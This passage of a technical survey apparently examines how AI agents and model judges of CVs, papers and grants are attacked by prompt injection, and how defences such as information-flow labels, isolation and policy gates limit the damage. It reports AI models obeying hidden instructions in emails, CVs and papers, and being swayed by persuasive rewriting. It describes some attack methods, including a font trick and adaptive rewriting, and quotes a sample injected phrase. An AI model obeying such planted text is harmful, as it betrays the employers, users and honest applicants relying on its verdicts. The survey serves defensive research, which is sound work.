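| Deputy copies the attacker's value | Succeeds | Can succeed | Stopped | Stopped |
| Attacker's setting decides which value the deputy writes | Succeeds | Can succeed | Can succeed | Stopped |
| Deputy picks up a leftover capability | Succeeds | Can succeed | Stopped | Stopped |

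Full tracking slows programs down more than tracking copies does, and it blocks more harmless programs. For example, it would halt a program that chooses between 41 and 42 based on a less trusted setting, even if no attacker were present.

The definition also needs an exception for influence that the system's owner wants to allow. In Rajani and colleagues' version of the story, a larger program cost more to compile, so Tymshare's customers affected their own bills. A strict check would stop the compiler from writing any bill. Rajani and colleagues therefore let the programmer endorse a step, which means explicitly allowing data of untrusted origin to influence a protected result. The compiler's programmer would endorse the step that calculates the bill but not the step that writes the output file, so the original attack would still fail.

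The theorem does not cover what happens inside an endorsed step. If the billing calculation had a bug that let customers set their own price, the system would accept the result.

### Labels in FIDES

Ordinary programs keep values in separate variables, so a system can track each one. A language model combines its whole context into one reply, and nobody can say exactly which parts of the context influenced it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), a system built at Microsoft that therefore assumes everything the model has read influenced everything it writes.

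Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. An integrity label marks it as trusted, $T$, or untrusted, $U$. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both pieces may read it. For example, suppose that Ann, Bob and Cara may read a trusted document, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read an untrusted email. The label on a summary of both is:

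$$(T, \{A,B,C\}) \sqcup (U, \{B,C,D\}) = (U, \{B,C\})$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ means "combined with". A model's reply gets the combined label of its whole context, including the conversation so far.

A deterministic gate then checks each tool call against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if the decision to act and the details of the action are both trusted. It may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. Developers can apply both rules to a tool, or they can allow a disclosure that the second rule forbids if the decision to make it was trusted, since the user presumably intended it. Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the developer's instructions, the models and the tools are trustworthy, and that attackers can change only the data the tools read.

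Under these rules alone, an assistant that read one email from a stranger could take no consequential action for the rest of the conversation, which would make it nearly useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme form of this "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels stop being informative. Some researchers try to estimate which inputs influenced a reply and ignore the rest. *APPA* (2026), another system for controlling information flow, could use the resulting narrower labels, but only if the estimates are sound, because an attacker could exploit any influence they missed.

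FIDES instead keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. It builds on Willison's dual-model pattern, but hides a field in a variable only if the field would change the label on the planner's context. In a list of emails, the planner might receive a trusted date next to a variable name that stands for an untrusted subject line. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents, or have an isolated model process them. It can also open the variable, but this makes its context untrusted, and the gate then restricts its later actions.

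The isolated model can return an answer of a fixed type, and FIDES adds the type to the label. A policy author who decides that a single bit is too little to be dangerous can endorse true-or-false answers, letting them influence consequential actions.

### One email task

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting. FIDES can do this in five steps:

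1. The planner calls the tool that reads email. FIDES stores the three emails and shows the planner only a variable name.
2. The planner has the isolated model check the emails for a meeting request and return only "true" or "false".
3. The planner opens that answer and sees "true".
4. The planner has the isolated model extract the date, time and participants, which FIDES stores in another variable.
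5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable, without seeing the details.

Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger. The instruction fails because the isolated model that reads it has no tools, and the planner, which has tools, sees only one word. But the attacker can still make the isolated model return "true" when nobody asked for a meeting, and can supply a false time or an unwanted participant. A policy that accepted only trusted event details would block the false ones, but it would also block every real invitation from an untrusted sender.

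Strictly speaking, the word "true" is also untrusted, so the planner's context contains untrusted text after step 3. The policy allows the calendar call in step 5 only because it makes an exception for answers of this type.

This is a data-dependent task, because no single sequence of tool calls and final response is correct for every possible mailbox. If nobody has asked for a meeting, the assistant should not create one. Sending the three emails to a colleague on Slack is a data-independent task, because the calls are the same whatever the emails contain. Sending a summary is also data-independent, as long as the isolated model writes it. FIDES can complete data-independent tasks without letting the planner see any untrusted text. Data-dependent tasks usually require an exception, unless the agent has no consequential action left to take after reading the data.

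### Attacks on FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark used for AGENTCAP. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions to use them. They compared FIDES with a basic agent that reads everything directly, an agent that could pass variables around but never open them, and a defence called tool filtering, in which the model discards the tools it does not need before it starts work. All of these used GPT-4o.

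| Agent | Successful attacks without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 0 |
| Tool filtering | 20 | Not tested |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |
| Variables that the planner cannot open | 0 | 0 |

Without policy checks, FIDES was no safer than tool filtering, because the planner could read a variable containing hostile text and still use all its tools. Adding the checks stopped the remaining attacks, and did so just as completely for the basic agent. The purpose of hiding text in variables is therefore to let an agent finish more work under the same rules.

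The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack targets, so the labels fitted the test perfectly. An employer would have to label its own data without a list of future attacks, and untrusted text labeled as trusted would pass through the gate. But the gate does not read the attacker's text, so rewording an attack has no effect on it. To get through, the adaptive attacks that defeated filters would have to exploit a wrong label or a loophole in the policy.

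The tested policy had a possible loophole. For payments, it checked whether the decision to pay was trusted but not where the recipient and amount came from. If a user asked the agent to pay a bill and the planner passed the account number along in a variable, a malicious bill could redirect the money. AGENTCAP's source check is designed to catch this. FIDES could also enforce a stricter rule, and Costa and colleagues describe one for messages that requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted content.

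They also changed how AgentDojo counts successes. The benchmark originally recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks, and 14 against the agent that could not open variables. After inspecting the cases by hand, Costa and colleagues removed three types:

- AgentDojo sometimes counted an attack when the agent tried to use a tool, even though the gate had blocked it.
- Their policy deliberately allowed some of the actions, such as creating a calendar event with no other participants.
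- Some attacks changed only the text of the agent's answer. In one, hidden text told a travel assistant to say that the user should visit a certain place because it was "incredibly gorgeous".

FIDES does not try to stop text-only attacks, because they neither change the agent's tool calls nor reveal secrets. It still labels the answer as untrusted, so a developer could warn the user or withhold the answer. Costa and colleagues say that using only trusted text in answers would prevent these attacks but could make the agent much less useful. Allowing them is reasonable for an assistant whose main risk is stolen data, but a dishonest job applicant could use one to get an undeserved recommendation from an AI judge.

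### The cost in completed tasks

The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it. The last column shows results with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

| Area | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks | FIDES with o1, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
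| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that under the same policy checks, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. This comparison is useful for choosing how to build an agent once its owner has decided to enforce the policy. An owner who is still deciding will care more about how FIDES compares with an unprotected agent. Averaged over the four areas, FIDES with checks completed 34 points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent with GPT-4o and 23 points fewer with o1.

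The stronger model helped most with travel tasks, where many tools remain available in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaves. GPT-4o often failed at these tasks because it confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1 and no policy checks, FIDES's completion rate was only 6.3 percentage points below the basic agent's, so a good model can handle the variables with little loss.

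A stronger model helps less when the policy forbids the task. Data-dependent tasks make up 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, compared with 10% for travel and 5% for office work. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the gate blocks the resulting payment as intended. In one case, a user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden from the agent, so it judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password. The gate allowed this because the amounts were trusted.

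The tested version of FIDES did not restrict the isolated model's answers to fixed types, so the results do not show how many tasks the one-bit exception would recover or whether attackers could exploit it.

Other systems have had similar drawbacks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a design that checks an agent's programs with an existing programming language's security tools. The design lets a model that handles untrusted data use tools freely until it has read that data, whereas the dual-model pattern would give it no tools at all. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on its information-flow policies still cut completed Slack tasks from 15 to 8 out of 21.

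Microsoft nevertheless announced in May 2026 that developers could use FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*).

### Secrets that leak through choices

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. This property requires that, for any fixed sequence of the agent's steps, changing the secret data does not change the steps' effect on anything the public can see. An agent that copies a bank balance into a public message violates this, because a different balance would produce a different message.

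Suppose the agent sends a harmless message only if the balance is above £10,000. The message's content doesn't depend on the balance, so explicit secrecy allows it, but anyone who sees the message learns that the balance is above £10,000. The same gap let an attacker choose between 41 and 42, though in that case information got into the protected data instead of leaking out.

Non-interference, a stronger property, would close the gap by requiring that secret data not affect anything an outsider can observe, including which actions the agent takes. Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent to do anything publicly visible after using a tool that might read a secret. For example, an assistant could not check a private calendar and then reply to an invitation. They point out that other systems, including one that tracks private data on phones,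 guarantee only explicit secrecy for the same reason. Their proof also doesn't cover leaks through timing, and it assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same input.

Systems that do try to track choices can easily miss some. Garby and colleagues found an example in CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that runs a model's plan as a small program. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it in a step that depends on a secret. An attacker can arrange for the program to change a public variable only when a secret balance is low. When the balance is high, the variable stays unchanged, so CaMeL doesn't mark it as secret, and the program can use it to decide whether to send an email.

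Garby and colleagues instead designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value and every conversation with a model carries a label. They proved a form of non-interference for all programs in the language, including those a model writes while the agent runs, and checked the proof by computer. An outsider may still learn something from whether a program finishes.

### Who decides what to trust

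Every system of this kind needs endorsement, and its security depends heavily on who may endorse data and when. Garby and colleagues criticise the exception that FIDES makes for small answers, because a reviewer examining a particular run can't tell whether a true-or-false value that passed the gate was an intended exception or a real leak. In LLMbda, a program has to endorse data with an explicit command, which a reviewer can search for. Garby and colleagues also proved that endorsing untrusted data cannot expose secrets, though it can let an attacker influence the agent's actions.

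They built an agent in which a model writes the whole plan, including any endorsements, before it reads untrusted data. They tested it with three models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In about two-thirds of the attacked runs, however, the plan would never have included the tool the attacker needed, so separating the planner from the data was enough to stop the attack. The labels mattered in the other 423 runs, which included both successful attacks.

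Both involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the agent endorsed the file because the user had told it to follow the instructions there. When Garby and colleagues removed the agent's ability to endorse data, the attack failed, but so did honest requests of this kind. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5, although there were only 16 tasks and the margins of error are about 20 points.

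CaMeL failed on the same type of request. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as "the semantic limit of information-flow defences". If the user wanted the agent to follow the file's instructions, a label can show that a payment request came from the file but not whether the request is honest.

Another option is to ask a person. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a successor to FIDES. Its planner can see the labels and the policy, so it can look for a way to do the task without breaking any rules. When it has to open an untrusted variable, it can ask the user to endorse the contents first. If an email lists ten jobs for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

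The table shows how the two systems performed on AgentDojo. The last column gives the total number of human interventions across all the tasks the agent completed.

| Model and agent | Tasks completed without human help | With unlimited human help | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o, Prudentia | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| GPT-5, FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
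| GPT-5, Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Showing the rules to GPT-4o made it less able to work alone, but GPT-5 used them to complete many more tasks without help. Prudentia with GPT-5 completed about as many tasks unsupervised as an unprotected GPT-5 agent, which completed 72.3% with a person approving every consequential action. Much of the loss that Costa and colleagues measured may therefore disappear as models get better at planning with the rules in mind. However, Prudentia is more expensive to run. With GPT-4o, it cost an average of 3.9 cents per banking task, compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES and 0.4 cents for a basic agent with policy checks.

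Kolluri and colleagues assume that users will stop every harmful action and approve every legitimate one. They acknowledge that people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking, and leave the design of clearer requests to future work. Fewer requests should help, but each endorsement then covers more. A user who approves ten actions separately has ten chances to notice a strange one. A recruiter who endorses a CV also endorses any white text in it, and the planner will then treat that text as trusted.

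## Can any design protect the verdict itself?

A CV-screening judge is useful only if what an applicant writes can change the score. If a rule barred untrusted text from influencing the score, every applicant judged under the same criteria would get the same score. The employer therefore has to endorse the applicant's influence. Provenance labels cannot separate acceptable influence from the rest, because a hidden command and a mention of a genuine degree both come from the applicant.

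What the employer actually wants is narrower. The score should depend on the applicant's qualifications but not on how the CV presents them. If $q(x)$ stands for the qualifications that CV $x$ gives good reason to believe in, the rule is:

$$f(x, C) = f(x', C) \quad \text{whenever} \quad q(x) = q(x')$$

A deterministic gate could enforce this only by computing $q(x)$, which is what the employer bought the language model to do. Restricting the judge's output to one bit doesn't solve the problem either, because if "yes" means an interview, the applicant only needs to manipulate that bit.

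### Persuasion without instructions

Peer review is a good place to test the narrower rule, because researchers can rewrite a paper without changing its results. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, built software to do this. It could rewrite a paper's abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and rephrase the methods without changing the facts, but it could not alter the data, figures, equations or proofs. A model judge reviewed each version under a major conference's official guidelines. The software used the reviews to choose its next edits and kept only versions that did better, for up to eight rounds.

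Across three judges, the average score rose by 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Edits that changed how the judge interpreted the work, such as a longer discussion, helped much more than polishing sentences or reformatting tables. Highlighting strengths reliably raised scores, but arguing against criticisms often lowered them. The judges also tended to treat discussing a limitation as fixing it.

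Some of the increase may be deserved, since clear writing makes a paper better and human reviewers reward it too. But these edits contain no hidden text for a filter to find, and they don't break any conference's rules.

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports a cheaper attack that rewrites only the abstract and needs no knowledge of the reviewing model. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the original AI review recommended rejection. It raised ratings by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. Running the attack on a ten-page paper took about five minutes and cost a dollar.

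Hidden commands work much better on some models than on others. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 judges on 898 papers from three conferences. They altered a font so that human readers saw a copyright notice where software extracted an order to give only a positive review. The table shows how many papers then rose from below 8 out of 10 to 8 or more.

| Judge | Low-scoring papers raised to 8 or more, lowest and highest of three conferences |
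|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25.8% to 94.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.6% to 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% to 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% to 4.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% |

GPT-5.4 mini initially scored almost every paper below 8, so that threshold was hard to reach. But the hidden order raised its score at all in only 8% to 22% of papers. Rewritten abstracts raised the same model's ratings by nearly a point on average. The two studies measured success differently, but together they suggest that a model can learn to ignore commands and still be swayed by persuasive wording.

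### What isolation can guarantee

No design can guarantee that text in a CV won't distort that CV's score, but a good design can confine the damage to that score. Scoring each CV in isolation, as in the map-reduce design, prevents one CV from changing another's score. If code also limits what a score can trigger, for example to an interview for that candidate, a manipulated judge cannot trigger an unrelated action.

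Putting several candidates' texts in one prompt removes the protection between them. Yue and Yao (2025), in *Efficient but Vulnerable*, studied batching, in which a company saves money by sending several users' questions to a model together. They put five questions in each batch and added an instruction to one of them, such as to subtract 1 from every answer. On maths problems, these instructions cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 92.0% to 24.6%. Doubling the batch size made little difference. Telling the model to treat each question independently cut the attack success rate to below 2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but did much less for smaller models. Newer models may keep questions apart better. Still, an employer who batches CVs gives up isolation, even if the judge returns a separate score for each one.

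Asking a model to rank candidates has the same problem. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), Baxi, Xu and colleagues gave two models ten invented CVs in one prompt. Five candidates had ten years' experience, and the other five had the required minimum of five years. When a less experienced candidate's CV included a sentence telling the model to rank that candidate above everyone else, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved the candidate up by an average of 6.5 places. The less experienced candidates cannot have started lower than eighth on average, so they must have finished close to first. The average gain with GPT-4o mini was 2.6 places.

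The benefit shrank as more applicants used the trick, and among equally qualified candidates it almost vanished once about 80% used it. Baxi and colleagues did not measure the effect on honest candidates, but a candidate can move up a ranking only if someone else moves down.

Comparing fewer texts at a time does not make the judge harder to fool. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in passages that a model had previously passed over. GPT-4.1 mini then preferred the doctored passage at least 96% of the time, whether it compared two passages or four. Larger models were generally easier to fool. The study did not test scoring passages one at a time, so it does not show whether isolated scoring is harder to manipulate. Isolation helps by limiting what a successful attack can affect.

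An employer who wants comparisons can keep some of this protection by comparing each pair of CVs in its own fresh prompt and having code count the wins. Each dishonest CV then appears in only one of an honest candidate's comparisons, so three dishonest CVs can change that candidate's total by at most three wins. For 200 CVs, this takes 19,900 comparisons instead of 200 separate scores.

### An example with 200 CVs

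Suppose 200 people apply for ten interview places and three of them put injections in their CVs. If all the CVs share a prompt, one successful injection could set the whole list, for example by naming ten friends or excluding the strongest rivals. With isolated scoring, the three injected CVs can take at most three places, so the seven highest-scoring honest candidates are certain to get interviews.

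The next table shows how many places the employer would lose on average. It assumes that the three attacks succeed independently and, for the shared prompt, that one success controls all ten places.

| Success rate of each injection | Places lost with isolated scoring, at most | Places lost with a shared prompt, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| 2% | 0.06 | 0.6 |

On these numbers, a judge that is hard to fool protects more places than isolation does, which supports the case for detection. Switching to such a judge while keeping the shared prompt cuts the loss from 9.7 places to 0.6, whereas isolating the original judge cuts it only to 2.1. However, the employer has to estimate the 2% from tests, and a new attack could make that estimate badly wrong. Isolation's limit of three places holds against any attack, because it depends only on the number of dishonest applicants. That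 also means isolation gives little protection if dozens of them compete for ten places.

### Twenty attempts

A low success rate also means less if the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is:

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt to manipulate the verdict has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Limiting each person to three attempts reduces their chance to about 14%.

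Real attempts are rarely independent. A judge may reject the same trick every time, while an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula suggests. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) describes an attack that improves a hidden prompt against a substitute reviewer until the paper scores 10. A limit on submissions does not restrict practice against a substitute, and enforcing the limit requires a reliable way to tell when two accounts belong to the same person.

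Resubmitting can raise an applicant's score even without an attack. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study that had models review the same conference papers ten times. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score every time for only 56.5% of papers. An applicant near the cut-off could therefore resubmit until they got a high score. The employer can prevent this by storing the first score and reusing it unless the CV changes substantively, or by averaging the scores of all versions instead of taking the best.

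The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has tightened its rules on authors who submit many slight variations of one paper. Its 2026 rules require an author's related submissions to cite and discuss each other, and ICML may reject all of them if they do not. But if one conference rejects a paper, the author can usually send it to another.

### Hidden prompts in research papers

Academic peer review has produced the best public record of people trying to manipulate model judges. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) examines 18 manuscripts on a preprint site that were found in July 2025 to contain hidden instructions to AI reviewers. In Lin's tests, such prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for a negative review or critical comments.

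Some authors defended the practice. One, whose paper a conference had rejected over a hidden prompt, compared it to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it (*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review*, Blog of the APA, 2025). On this view, the prompt harms only reviewers who break the rules by using AI. ICML rejected the argument, writing that an author who offers a bribe is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). ICML did allow hidden prompts that only reveal whether a reviewer used AI.

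Conferences then wrote rules against the practice. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) decided to treat a hidden request for a positive review as attempted collusion at its 2026 meeting. If the request works, the reviewer who submitted the AI's review is responsible too. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject every paper by an author whose submission contains an injection, even if some co-authors did not know about it.

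ICML also used hidden prompts. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 for each paper and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The organisers found 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and a human checked each one. They then rejected 497 papers, which Agarwal and colleagues link to 398 of those reviewers.

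This shows that hidden text in a PDF can influence reviews at a real conference, and that many people will let a model judge for them after promising not to. The instructions were only to include harmless phrases, so this does not show how often a hidden prompt could change a score.

These traps can also get honest authors into trouble, because a hidden prompt no longer proves that the author cheated once organisers plant them too. The NeurIPS conference used the same method in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt. He changed his mind after finding hidden prompts in a second paper.

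The rules have not ended the practice. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (November 2026) reported that prompts for AI reviewers had appeared in published papers. The publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a paper containing phrases such as "immediately write a positive review", according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Publication does not prove that a prompt worked, since human reviewers may have liked the paper. Masnick and Moody's *prompt injection*, a series of posts on the website Techdirt, includes a case from outside science, in which a litigant without a lawyer hid prompts in court filings and hid more after being caught.

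### Grant applications and signed records

Public funding agencies are considering model judges for grant applications, where a verdict can be worth a lot of money and rejected applicants may have a right to an explanation. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes a system that keeps the scoring method secret but lets an outside auditor check that the agency followed it.

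Software first records a hash of the application and removes anything a human reader would not see, such as hidden layers and invisible characters. It also looks for instructions to the model and lists every suspicious item in a report. The model then runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The environment signs a record containing the hashes of the original and cleaned applications, measurements that identify the model and scoring guide, the time, and the result. A human panel receives this record and the application and makes the final decision.

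An auditor can use the record to confirm that the agency ran the approved model on the right application and did not change the score afterwards. Bicakci emphasises that the record does not show the score was fair or correct. An application that fooled the model would still get a valid signature.

Cleaning the application should remove many hidden commands, though software that reads a file's underlying text could miss techniques like the altered font that Li and colleagues used. One of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues built for CVs turns each page into an image, then uses a model that can read images to compare what a person would see with the text that software extracts. An agency could go further and have the judge read only the image. The judge would then see what the panel sees, but visible persuasion would still work.

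Bicakci expects secrecy to stop applicants from tailoring their proposals to the model, arguing that they cannot systematically exploit behaviour they cannot observe. Gal's results cast doubt on this, because abstracts rewritten without knowledge of the reviewing model still worked. The proposed system also sends applicants score reports, which help them appeal bad decisions but give attackers the kind of feedback that Yang and colleagues' software used.

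### Checks that do not rely on the judge

Independent evidence reduces how much the score depends on the applicant's text. Suppose a share $w$ of the score comes from evidence $z$ that the applicant cannot alter, such as a supervised work test or a degree confirmed by the university, and the model judge supplies the rest:

$$s = w\,v(z) + (1-w)\,f(x, C)$$

If both parts run from 0 to 100 and $w$ is 0.7, nothing written in the CV can move the total by more than 30 points, though that may be enough to change the outcome when candidates are close together. The employer can also have code refuse an interview to anyone without a confirmed qualification, so that a fooled judge can promote only people who meet the minimum. This works less well for qualities that nobody can verify easily, such as the originality of a research proposal. Applicants may also influence the evidence indirectly, for instance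 by choosing their own referees.

People can check some of the verdicts, but a random sample of all applications is a poor way to find successful attacks. A recruiter who reads ten of the 200 CVs at random has only a 14% chance of seeing any of the three injected ones. If the recruiter instead reads the ten on the shortlist, they will see every injected CV that won a place.

The recruiter should also look just below the cut-off. With isolated scoring, three injected CVs can push an honest candidate down by at most three places, so anyone who lost an interview must be among the top 13. In a pool of 10,000 with 100 injected CVs, the recruiter would have to read the top 110. A shared prompt gives no such limit, because one injection could send a strong candidate to the bottom. The recruiter won't know exactly how many CVs are injected and should leave a generous margin.

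The audit works only if the recruiter forms an independent opinion. Gal warns that an inflated AI review could push an editor from rejection towards acceptance. Recruiters should therefore read the CV before seeing the judge's score, and should also see the text the judge received.

The same problem weakens the promise that a model will only advise. AAAI, an AI conference, ran a trial of AI reviews for its 2026 meeting that banned numerical ratings and automatic decisions and required human oversight. Because the AI gives no score, software can't use one to sort or reject papers, which removes the easiest way for an attack to take effect. But a written review can still persuade people, and ICML's experience suggests that some busy reviewers will copy what the model wrote.

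An AI judge's advice is safest when people have time to correct a mistake. An employer can cancel an interview more easily than a job contract, and an agency can hold back a grant payment until the panel has checked the applicant's claims. The employer should also keep the applications just below the cut-off until the audit is finished, because an honest applicant who loses a place rarely learns why.

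### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Most existing tests measure whether a model obeyed an instruction or changed a score. A decisive test would measure whether the wrong person was selected. *ResumeShield* comes closest because it counts only changed screening outcomes, and it also includes an attacker who adapts.

Researchers could extend this by using applications whose quality they had established independently, for example through work tests. Attackers could practise on other models, use hidden commands or visible rewriting, and resubmit as often as a real employer allows. The researchers would run the same attacks against a shared prompt and against isolated scoring, each with an ordinary judge and one trained to resist manipulation. They would also need applicants who improved their writing without trying to manipulate the judge, to separate the effect of an attack from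 the benefit of a clearer CV. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attackers succeed, they would need about 300 independent attackers and no successes.

If the resistant judge awarded hardly any more undeserved places under attack than it does through ordinary inconsistency, detection would be enough for most hiring decisions, and isolation would be a low-effort precaution. If visible rewriting kept winning places from the best available judges, employers would need isolation to limit how many places were lost, and outside evidence and human readers to decide who deserved them.

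## Can permissions be derived from ordinary language, and at what cost?

Limiting a judge's tools can stop a fooled judge from leaking records or sending email, but someone first has to decide the limits. Tymshare's programmers could have set them in advance, because the compiler did the same job for every customer. An assistant that takes requests in ordinary language has a different job each time. If a recruiter types "let the people we rejected on Friday know", no programmer will have written a rule for that request. The assistant needs permission to look up and email only those applicants, and it should lose that permission afterwards.

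A model could translate the request into a policy. Surapani and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the model that needs permission also writes the rules. If the model has read hostile text, the attacker can influence the policy, and a deterministic gate will then enforce the attacker's rule. ScopeGate avoids this by banning model output from its policies, but then a person has to foresee every request. Surapani and colleagues suggest three alternatives, none of which yet comes with a guarantee. The system could show the user a readable policy to approve or narrow, an organisation could approve templates for common tasks in advance, or researchers could develop a formal translation from ordinary language to permissions.

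Models also write bad policies when nobody is attacking them. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that a model working in a single step made errors in 62.5% of the policies that should have forbidden something. Often it set the default to "not allowed" but left out the rule that actively denies the action, and some systems then let the action through. Another typical error was changing "the assigned nurse" to any nurse. Policies with these errors pass the usual syntax checks. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) reports that even frontier models often break the intended rules. It also reports that untrained models rarely wrote valid code in Cedar, a policy language, but often had the logic right when they did, so training can fix part of the problem.

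### Letting a model write the policy

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a model write the policy but restrict how it can change the policy later. The model writes the first version from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has seen any outside data. Each rule names a tool and limits its arguments, and a gate blocks any call that no rule allows. As the agent works, the model can propose changes. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent replaces $P$ with $P'$ automatically only when:

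$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A solver, which is ordinary software for settling logical questions, makes this comparison. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval.

Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. This takes three more tools, so expanding the policy needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent automatically narrows the policy to allow posting only to that recipient. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding, the solver detects that the rule adds a permission, and the approver can refuse it.

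Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where 39.9% of attacks succeeded without protection. The first policy alone cut that rate to 2.5%. Letting the model update the policy, with every expansion approved automatically, cut it to 1.0%, and using a careful human reviewer instead cut it to zero. The agent completed about as many tasks as before, and only 6% of updates needed approval. On a second benchmark, model-written policies reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%, while hand-written rules reduced it to zero. Shi and colleagues wrote the hand-written rules for a benchmark they knew, so an employer's own rules would probably do worse.

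The 1.0% figure should be read with caution because, when the system approves every expansion, the solver blocks nothing and safety depends on the policy-writing model detecting attacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern about updates that follow hostile tool results, and adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand.

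Progent has nevertheless survived stronger tests than most defences. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked ten defences with software that rewrites an injection after seeing only whether earlier versions worked. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, five defences had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacks got past all of these except Progent. PIGuard, for example, had blocked every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the adaptive ones through.

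Progent's guarantee also depends on a narrow initial policy. If "pay my rent" produces a rule that allows payments to anyone, it already permits payments to an attacker. A forged bill could then lead the model to narrow the rule to the attacker's account, without anyone having to approve the change.

### Who may fill in which part of a permission

Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, deal with this by dividing each permission into fields and letting only one kind of source fill each field. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and create one issue (a task report) in a named repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Their system, IntentCap, recognises four sources.

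| Source | What it may decide | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Goal, files, destinations and approvals | The two PDFs and the repository org/proj |
| Workflow instructions | Steps of the procedure | Extract, save, report |
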